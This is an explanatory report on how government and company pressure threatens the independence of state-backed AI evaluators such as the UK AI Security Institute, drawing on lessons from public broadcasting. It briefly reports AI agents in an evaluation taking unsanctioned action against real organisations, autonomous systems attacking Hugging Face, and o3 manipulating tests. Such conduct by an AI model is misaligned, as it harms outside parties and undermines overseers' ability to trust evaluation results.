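# Lessons from public broadcasting for keeping state-backed AI evaluation bodies independent

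## What are state-backed AI evaluation bodies, and what would make one independent?

A state-backed AI evaluation body is a publicly funded organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The British government founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and the United States, the European Union and some ten other countries have followed. Governments want such bodies because AI companies do most of the testing of their own models, and outsiders cannot check the results. But these bodies depend on both governments and AI companies. Governments fund them, choose their leaders and can stop them publishing, and in most countries AI companies decide whether they get access to a new model before its release. Public broadcasters such as the BBC have depended on governments in much the same way for about a century. Some kept their independence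 and others lost it, so their history can help show what protects it.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, British ministers set out four areas to test:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for example in hacking or in making biological or chemical weapons
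- effects on society, such as manipulation and discrimination
- the strength of the system's own safeguards against misuse
- loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene

To test a model that a developer keeps on its own servers, evaluators need the developer's permission. They most want pre-deployment access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it, because the company can then fix the problems they find before anyone exploits them. Testers don't need permission for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, but by then attackers have the model too.

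The testers then set the model tasks and measure how far it gets. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the tasks that a model can reliably complete. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024. Testers also attack the model's safeguards, with some attacks automated and others devised by hand. The testing can go wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

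After the company hears the results, "They try to fix it, report something back to us," a computer scientist at the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen flaws that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to the think tank CEPA. AISI also publishes some results. Within a week, it published its evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of test results.

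The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote at the outset that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials cautioned that results from controlled tests are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk today. Independence matters in practice because an organisation that can only advise, on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot reproduce, has influence only as long as people believe it.

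### The bodies at the end of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is among the largest and best funded of these bodies. It says it has over 100 technical staff, and it has evaluated more than 30 models. AISI is a directorate, which means it is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished that department in July 2026, three years after its creation (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). AISI then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister.

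AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all voluntarily agreed to share models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, wants a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

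The American counterpart, called "the US centre" here, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, whose head is also the centre's acting director. Congress has not written the centre's duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, and neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally obliged to listen to it.

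The US centre is also small. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million this year, a third of it from a temporary loan, and says AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the regular $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

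Like AISI, the US centre cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way arguing for compulsory testing, objects that companies "can walk away at any time". The centre has the expertise to test models, but other government offices have the power to stop them. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way, that order did not follow from any systematic evaluation.

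The EU AI Office has legal power over AI companies that the British and American bodies lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines. Yet the AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate legal entity. A body can have a lot of power over companies and little independence from politicians, or the reverse.

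In 2024, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain, the US and the EU in founding a network of state-backed AI evaluation institutes. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. The network's members concentrate on shared methods of measurement. The AI Security Institute says the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

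Private and non-profit organisations called AI auditors also check AI companies' models or safety practices. Two of the best known are METR, a research institute in Berkeley, and Apollo Research in London, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models. These auditors do not answer to a minister, but like AISI, they need the companies' permission.

### What independence means

The most careful definition for this report's purposes comes from Hanretty (2009), *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, which studied 36 broadcasters statistically and six of them in historical detail. Hanretty defines a public broadcaster as one that the state funds in large part, through general taxation or a licence fee (a compulsory household charge reserved for public broadcasting). It must also broadcast mainly to residents of that state, have people appointed to its highest posts by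 state organs, and aim to provide a broad range of socially useful content. Hanretty left out channels with a public-service duty but no state money or no state appointments, because there is less reason to suspect them of political dependence.

On this account, political independence is the degree to which employees make day-to-day decisions about output without acting on, or in anticipation of, instructions, threats or inducements from politicians, and without considering whether a particular choice would harm those politicians' interests. The condition about anticipation is the demanding one, because an editor who drops a story for fear of angering a minister has lost independence even if the minister never contacts them.

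Staff are therefore independent if nobody pressures them, but also if they resist heavy pressure. Hanretty thinks resistance may even strengthen a broadcaster, because its rules for handling politicians' complaints gain authority each time managers use them. But constant pressure also wears people down, and giving in brings relief. We can learn little about independence from a list of ministers' angry phone calls unless we also know how staff responded.

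Independence is also different from a lack of bias. Left-wing journalists may make left-wing programmes that no party asked for. Similarly, researchers who join an AI evaluation body because they fear advanced AI might choose the tests most likely to alarm, without anyone telling them to. That would be a fault in the work rather than a loss of independence, but it could lead to a loss of independence later. Hanretty doubts that politicians would long tolerate a partisan broadcaster, and concludes that managers who want independence should minimise even the appearance of bias.

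Governments may still set goals. If a broadcaster agrees to carry a certain amount of some kind of programme, Hanretty considers that legitimate accountability, not interference. In an arm's-length arrangement, the government sets the purpose and the funding but does not make individual decisions. In 2005, for example, the Italian government complained to the Swedish government after Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, ran advertisements about its own freedom that included clips of Vladimir Putin and the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. The Swedish government replied that it could in no way interfere with SVT's output, and the matter eventually lapsed.

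AISI does not have an arm's-length arrangement of that kind. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that an earlier government planned a bill to give it one. As of November 2026, the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the MPs' committee. The reorganisation of July 2026 moved AISI closer to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced a new agency to run services such as civil service pensions and the Government Car Service "at arm's length", while AISI moved into the Cabinet Office itself. Until September, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of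 the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness probably helps AISI's findings reach people who can act on them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish its testing from politics.

Formal independence is the protection an organisation has in law, charter or contract. Actual independence, the kind Hanretty defines, concerns how staff decide in practice. Hanretty found that the two go together, though imperfectly. A body is captured when it loses all actual independence and serves the government or industry it should be independent of. It may still keep its name, staff and founding documents.

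Hanretty's definition of independence considers only politicians, but for an AI evaluator it should also include AI companies. Hanretty argued that economic interests are more diffuse than political ones and often contradict each other. For example, newspaper owners worried about their own advertising revenue pressed several countries to keep advertisements off public television. That reasoning does not carry over to AI, because a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each has an obvious interest in a favourable report and can refuse the evaluator access.

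An AI evaluation body is independent to the degree that its staff decide what to test, how to test it, what to conclude and what to report without acting on or anticipating instructions, threats or inducements from politicians or AI companies, and without considering whether a finding would harm either group's interests. Government may still tell the body to give cyber risks priority over persuasion. Staff may show a company a draft report and correct errors in it. They may also withhold the details of a flaw because criminals would use them. But if they withhold the same details because the company is about to launch the product, or because a minister has just praised it, they are not acting independently. Outsiders see the same omission whatever the reason, which makes an evaluator's actual independence hard to measure.

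### The comparison, and five points of control

AI evaluation bodies are comparable to public broadcasters because the state pays both to say things it may dislike. A public broadcaster reports on the ministers who decide its funding. An evaluator may have to report that a model is dangerous when the government is courting the company that made it, or that a model is no worse than its rivals when the government wants to ban it. Narayan told Parliament that the government is determined that Britain should seize the economic opportunity of AI, and that it also wants AISI to ground its policy in "independent evidence". Those two aims conflict when the evidence is bad for business.

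Anyone who wants to influence a public broadcaster without giving it orders can work through its leaders, its legal basis, its money or its freedom to publish. State-backed AI evaluators can be influenced in the same four ways, mostly with little to prevent it. Whoever appoints and dismisses the leaders can show staff what is safe to say, and in April 2026 the US centre's director lasted only days. The legal basis determines how easily a government can move, rename or abolish the body. Many broadcasters have a statute or a charter, a founding document that sets out a body's purpose, powers, governance and duties, whereas Burnham changed AISI's parent department in his first week in office. Whoever controls the money can reward or punish a body without mentioning a particular finding. Control over publication is the most direct of the four, because it can keep embarrassing results from the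 public. The US centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

Access to models is a fifth point of control over evaluators, and the broadcasters' experience offers much less guidance on it. A journalist shut out by a ministry can still call the opposition, read the accounts or talk to people in the street, but a tester can't examine an unreleased model without access to it. In Britain and the United States, companies decide whether to grant that access, so even a law that fully protected AISI from ministers would leave it dependent on the firms whose products it examines.

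## How have governments put pressure on these bodies so far?

Since early 2025 the US government has threatened the US centre with layoffs, renamed it twice, replaced one director within days and reportedly asked its staff to report to the White House. British ministers have renamed AISI and narrowed its work, but the most serious interference with AISI came from the US government, which in September 2026 asked American companies not to give the institute their new models. These actions affected the people, structure and models that testing depends on. None involved a public order to change a test result, and in some cases the governments may not have been thinking about the testers at all.

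### Layoffs and a new name, 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025, but the US centre survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she would leave. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) gives no sign that anyone forced her out, and agency heads often leave when the presidency changes party.

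The planned layoffs were a bigger threat. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees of NIST, the centre's parent agency. The plan was part of a government-wide drive by DOGE, the "efficiency" team led by Elon Musk, and it targeted workers on probation, which typically lasts a year. The US centre was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, so it could have lost most of them under a rule that didn't mention AI.

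Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Meyer's request for comment. Musk also owned xAI, which had not joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in helping the centre with its guidelines, but Meyer does not link this to the cuts. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. The centre narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), though it was not represented at that February's international AI summit in Paris.

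On 29 May, Axios expected the new name to keep the word "safety", but the name Lutnick announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did not. His stated reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

Journalists disagree about how much the renaming changed. FedScoop judged that the centre's main role was "more or less the same", since it would go on testing models and remain the industry's main contact in government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic". FedScoop seems to have been right about the testing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing new models and doing research as it had under Biden. But renaming can accompany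 real cuts to a programme. The National (2026) reported that when NIST renamed a related AI safety consortium in May 2026, it said the group would "continue some of its previous work", which implies that the rest would stop.

### Two directors gone in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the US centre. The White House removed Burns after four days, according to Transformer. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports a milder account from an unnamed official, who said the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell also reports that Burns was still going through onboarding at the time, so the sources don't agree on whether Burns had started the job. A department spokesman said on the record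 that the next director would be Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The link between Burns's removal and Anthropic comes from press reports. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns resign after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. That motive is plausible, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. But not every part of the government was avoiding the company, since the electronic intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the same time.

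The department could have defended passing over Burns on the grounds that a director who has just left one of the companies under test might go easy on former colleagues, or seem to. That is a reasonable concern for an independent evaluator, but the department did not raise it. If it had published a conflict-of-interest rule and applied it to everyone, staff would at least have known which past associations could count against them. Instead, they could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs over a past association with a company out of favour.

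In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The reason may have been trivial, but the public could no longer see the terms of the agreements.

Then the White House gave other agencies work that would naturally have gone to the centre. In an executive order of 2 June, it told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order to stop publishing assessments came soon afterwards. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd backed the administration's efforts to secure critical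 systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let the centre keep its own mission alongside the other agencies and, where possible, publish its research.

The centre had little influence over that month's biggest decision, the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. It seems to have tested the model only days before, according to Transformer, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on its abilities, but the outcome depended far more on a struggle among senior figures close to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled Amazon's complaints about Anthropic, while Fall held technical meetings. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across government. NDTV noted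 that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but did not name the centre.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary" (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The part of the department's April statement that Mitchell quotes doesn't mention this, and says Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead in evaluating AI models. Both statements could be true. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House pushed Fall out, and the fact that Burns left first is not enough reason to count Fall's departure as interference.

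The vacancy afterwards is easier to interpret. The Commerce Department said it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks", and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, filled in. The centre still had no permanent director by 8 November, according to ABC News. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has another job to protect and less time to run the centre.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

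On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the new term was "super intelligence", and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The next day NIST retitled its web page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), and by 12 October the US centre had its present name.

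As of early December, Trump's explanation for renaming AI "superintelligence" was that it is "not artificial, it's super" and that the new term is "much more accurate". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still saying "AI", even though Trump has called people who won't use the new term "the enemy".

This renaming is awkward for the centre, although it was not aimed at the centre and did not change what it tests. As Giella explains, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Whether any model has reached that level is the sort of thing the US centre ought to measure, but the president has given it a name that implies one has. A tester who reported that a new model fell well short of superintelligence would be contradicting the centre's own name.

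The administration later planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick, the secretary responsible for the centre, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage it, around the time of Burns's removal.

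The Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried on 8 November, described a less formal arrangement, in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. In both stories the centre is moving closer to the White House, but the details differ, and both rely on anonymous sources. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions and instead sent a statement about its new Super Intelligence Force and continued American leadership.

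Critics told the AP that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give the second view some support, because the centre's tests were competent but hardly influenced the decision on Anthropic's models. An office whose findings nobody is obliged to consider may have more influence if it is close to the people who make the decisions.

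But those people keep changing. By June, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. For eight months Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had been what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", but by early December she no longer held the post. An evaluation body whose influence comes from one patron can lose it when that patron leaves. This risk is greater with an informal reporting line than a formal one, because no document sets out what the staff must pass on or what they may refuse.

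### Pressure on AISI from London and Washington

British ministers renamed AISI before the Americans renamed theirs, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Meyer reported that they said openly that AISI would no longer focus on social problems such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. Effects on society had been one of the four areas in AISI's founding paper, so ministers had dropped part of its original purpose in a little over a year. In keeping with the new name, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director that September, according to Transformer.

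An elected government is entitled to decide that a public body should concentrate on hackers instead of bias. By Hanretty's definition, this is setting a goal, and it would threaten independence only if ministers had wanted to suppress particular findings. Nothing public suggests that they did. The episode matters because so little prevented the government from changing the body's purpose.

Washington interfered more abruptly. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who runs that office, is also one of the two people the US centre's officials would report to under the October plan. If both accounts are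 right, one White House office was trying to manage the American testers directly and the British testers through the companies that supply their models.

A senior administration official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies are American and that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet had the chance to patch theirs. But AISI was useful for this work. Transformer points out that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the US centre. This also suggests that the policy, if it was as old as the official implied,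 had not stopped AISI from getting access to earlier models.

The evidence here is better than for most of the American episodes, though much of it comes from unnamed officials. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, so people in both governments described it. Anthropic's own announcement said its Mythos 5.1 model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that AISI did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment, and Stan reports no evidence on whether OpenAI held anything back.

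On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared, so the interruption was probably longer for that model.

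### Why a British charter would not have helped

A charter as strong as any broadcaster's, with a protected director, guaranteed money and a right to publish, would have made it harder for British ministers to interfere with AISI in September 2026. It would not have constrained the White House, which made no demand of AISI or the British government. The White House spoke to two American companies about models on their own servers. A charter commits a state to treating one of its own bodies in a certain way, and it places no duty on foreign governments or companies.

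The companies also had good reason to comply with what was formally only a request. A company that saw what the June export controls did to Anthropic will be reluctant to test whether it can refuse.

Parliament could do more than a charter can by giving AISI the power to compel companies to share models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri note would require legislation. That power would help if a company were merely reluctant, but much less if Washington had ordered it not to share. The company would then have to break either British or American law, or stop selling the model in Britain. The EU AI Office has the power to demand access, but it would face the same conflict.

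Broadcasters rarely depend on foreign governments in this way. The Swedish government could decline to act on Italy's complaint about SVT because SVT did not need anything from Italy to broadcast, whereas AISI needs access to models from the United States. Transformer describes an agreement between AISI and the US centre to share research and testing, but the agreement did not preserve that access. Diplomacy probably restored it. Trump and Prime Minister Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before the story broke, although the public record does not show why the White House changed its mind.

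### The five points of control

The table sorts the events by what each government acted on, which shows where the bodies were easiest to pressure. A few events fit more than one row. For example, moving officials to the White House changes both their boss and the centre's place in government.

| Point of control | On the public record | Known mainly from press reports and unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
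| Leaders | Fall chosen in place of Burns, April 2026; Fall's resignation, July 2026; no permanent director by November | White House removal of Burns over past work at Anthropic |
| Legal basis | AISI's new name and narrower work, February 2025; the US centre's new names, June 2025 and autumn 2026; classified cyber testing given to other US agencies, June 2026; AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Plan to move three US officials to the White House, October 2026; request for informal reports to a White House office, November 2026 |
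| Money | None | Planned layoffs at NIST, February 2025 |
| Publication | Testing agreements gone from the Commerce website, May 2026 | Order to the US centre to stop publishing assessments, June 2026 |
| Access to models | AISI without Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | White House request to withhold new models, September 2026, and its reversal in October |

The legal basis has by far the most entries in the table. None of those changes needed a new law, because ministers and officials could rename, move or bypass these bodies by announcement. Funding has the fewest entries, which is a little surprising given how much broadcasters fear for theirs. The US centre's budget may be too small to be worth targeting, or moving and replacing people may be so easy that nobody has needed to use funding as pressure.

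These are all actions by governments, whereas Hanretty defines independence by how staff respond. According to two people who knew its work, the US centre's testing carried on as before, which is mildly reassuring. But their account dates from July, before the reported move towards the White House. The centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders can't compare newer ones with older ones to check whether it has since grown more cautious.

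## What hold do AI companies have over the people who test their models?

AI companies decide whether outsiders can test an unreleased model, how long they get and which evidence they may publish. They usually choose the testers too. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave AI auditors much deeper access than before and agreed not to block a finding just because it was unwelcome. But both kept the right to remove confidential material from the auditors' reports, and no law requires either to continue the arrangement.

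### Shortened and refused access

A company can weaken a test by allowing little time for it. In 2025 METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than it had had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Short tests tend to favour the company, because evaluators who run out of time miss abilities much more often than they report ones the model lacks.

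Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that American organisations similar to AISI did get the model. Anthropic said only US organisations could use the model for now, but did not explain why AISI, which had tested the original Mythos, had to wait. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

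*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the refusal raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office replied mildly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The reply may have been mild because AISI will want to test Anthropic's next model too.

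Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get these either, because of the White House request to withhold new models. Neither company answered Kelly's questions, so the evidence is weaker than for Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic gave its own account. The two episodes are also hard to separate, because Anthropic was already citing the US government before anyone had reported a request. It may have been following an earlier request, anticipating one, or making a business decision that happened to suit the US government.

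### The access terms of late 2026

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing from outside the company. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes teams that used their own methods to test early versions of a model for particular abilities or risks. A newer arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company and can see some of its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this kind of "ongoing, employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise, after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

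More than 100 researchers and practitioners soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a list of demands. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Under their terms, companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also asked for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

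Anthropic came closer to these conditions than OpenAI did. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

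A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, since a warning about a model is less useful once millions of people are using it. The table gives each assessor's terms, drawn from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the statements by OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

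| Evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; freedom to set priorities within it | Redaction of confidential information; possible delay |
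| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and past test transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Redaction of confidential information; possible delay |
| AISI at several companies | New models before release, if the company agrees | No comparable terms on the public record |

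Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It calls the work a pilot and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

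The tightest restrictions are on talking to employees. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee is unlikely to complain about management if management is listening. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

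OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. NPR gives no evidence that OpenAI fired him for helping them. Still, embedded assessors depend on helpful insiders, and other employees may conclude that helping assessors could put their jobs at risk.

Much less is known about the state-backed bodies' agreements. The US centre's agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and the Commerce Department renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. Companies share models with AISI voluntarily, but the public doesn't know how much time AISI gets or what a company can stop it publishing. Transluce, a small non-profit,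 has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It is odd that a government institute is less open about its terms. AISI could report the same things now without a new law, though a company might object.

### Redactions in practice

METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic shows how useful deep access can be, and how much a company can still hide. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure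 above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

That finding was mildly embarrassing for Anthropic, and METR published it anyway, which is good evidence that METR was independent. But outsiders could not check the work behind the report. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. A week later Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to hand over the unredacted report. White (2026) wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

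The reason is respectable, and someone worried about the pace of AI might not want Anthropic's methods to spread either. But the company under examination decides what is too sensitive to share, even when a parliamentary committee asks. AISI staff could perhaps read the full report in confidence and tell the committee whether the redactions were justified. Transluce's agreement contains a limited safeguard of this type, under which the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is meant to be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

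METR limits the damage by showing readers how much they are taking on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR listed the private material it had used, including five passages missing from Anthropic's public report, and tried to mark the conclusions that rested on that material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

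Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is too much trust for such a young science. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on a company's tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private and still give a meaningful opinion, because other accountants know what the opinion implies. AI evaluators have no such shared standard, so other researchers need to see the evidence.

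### Who pays, and who knows whom

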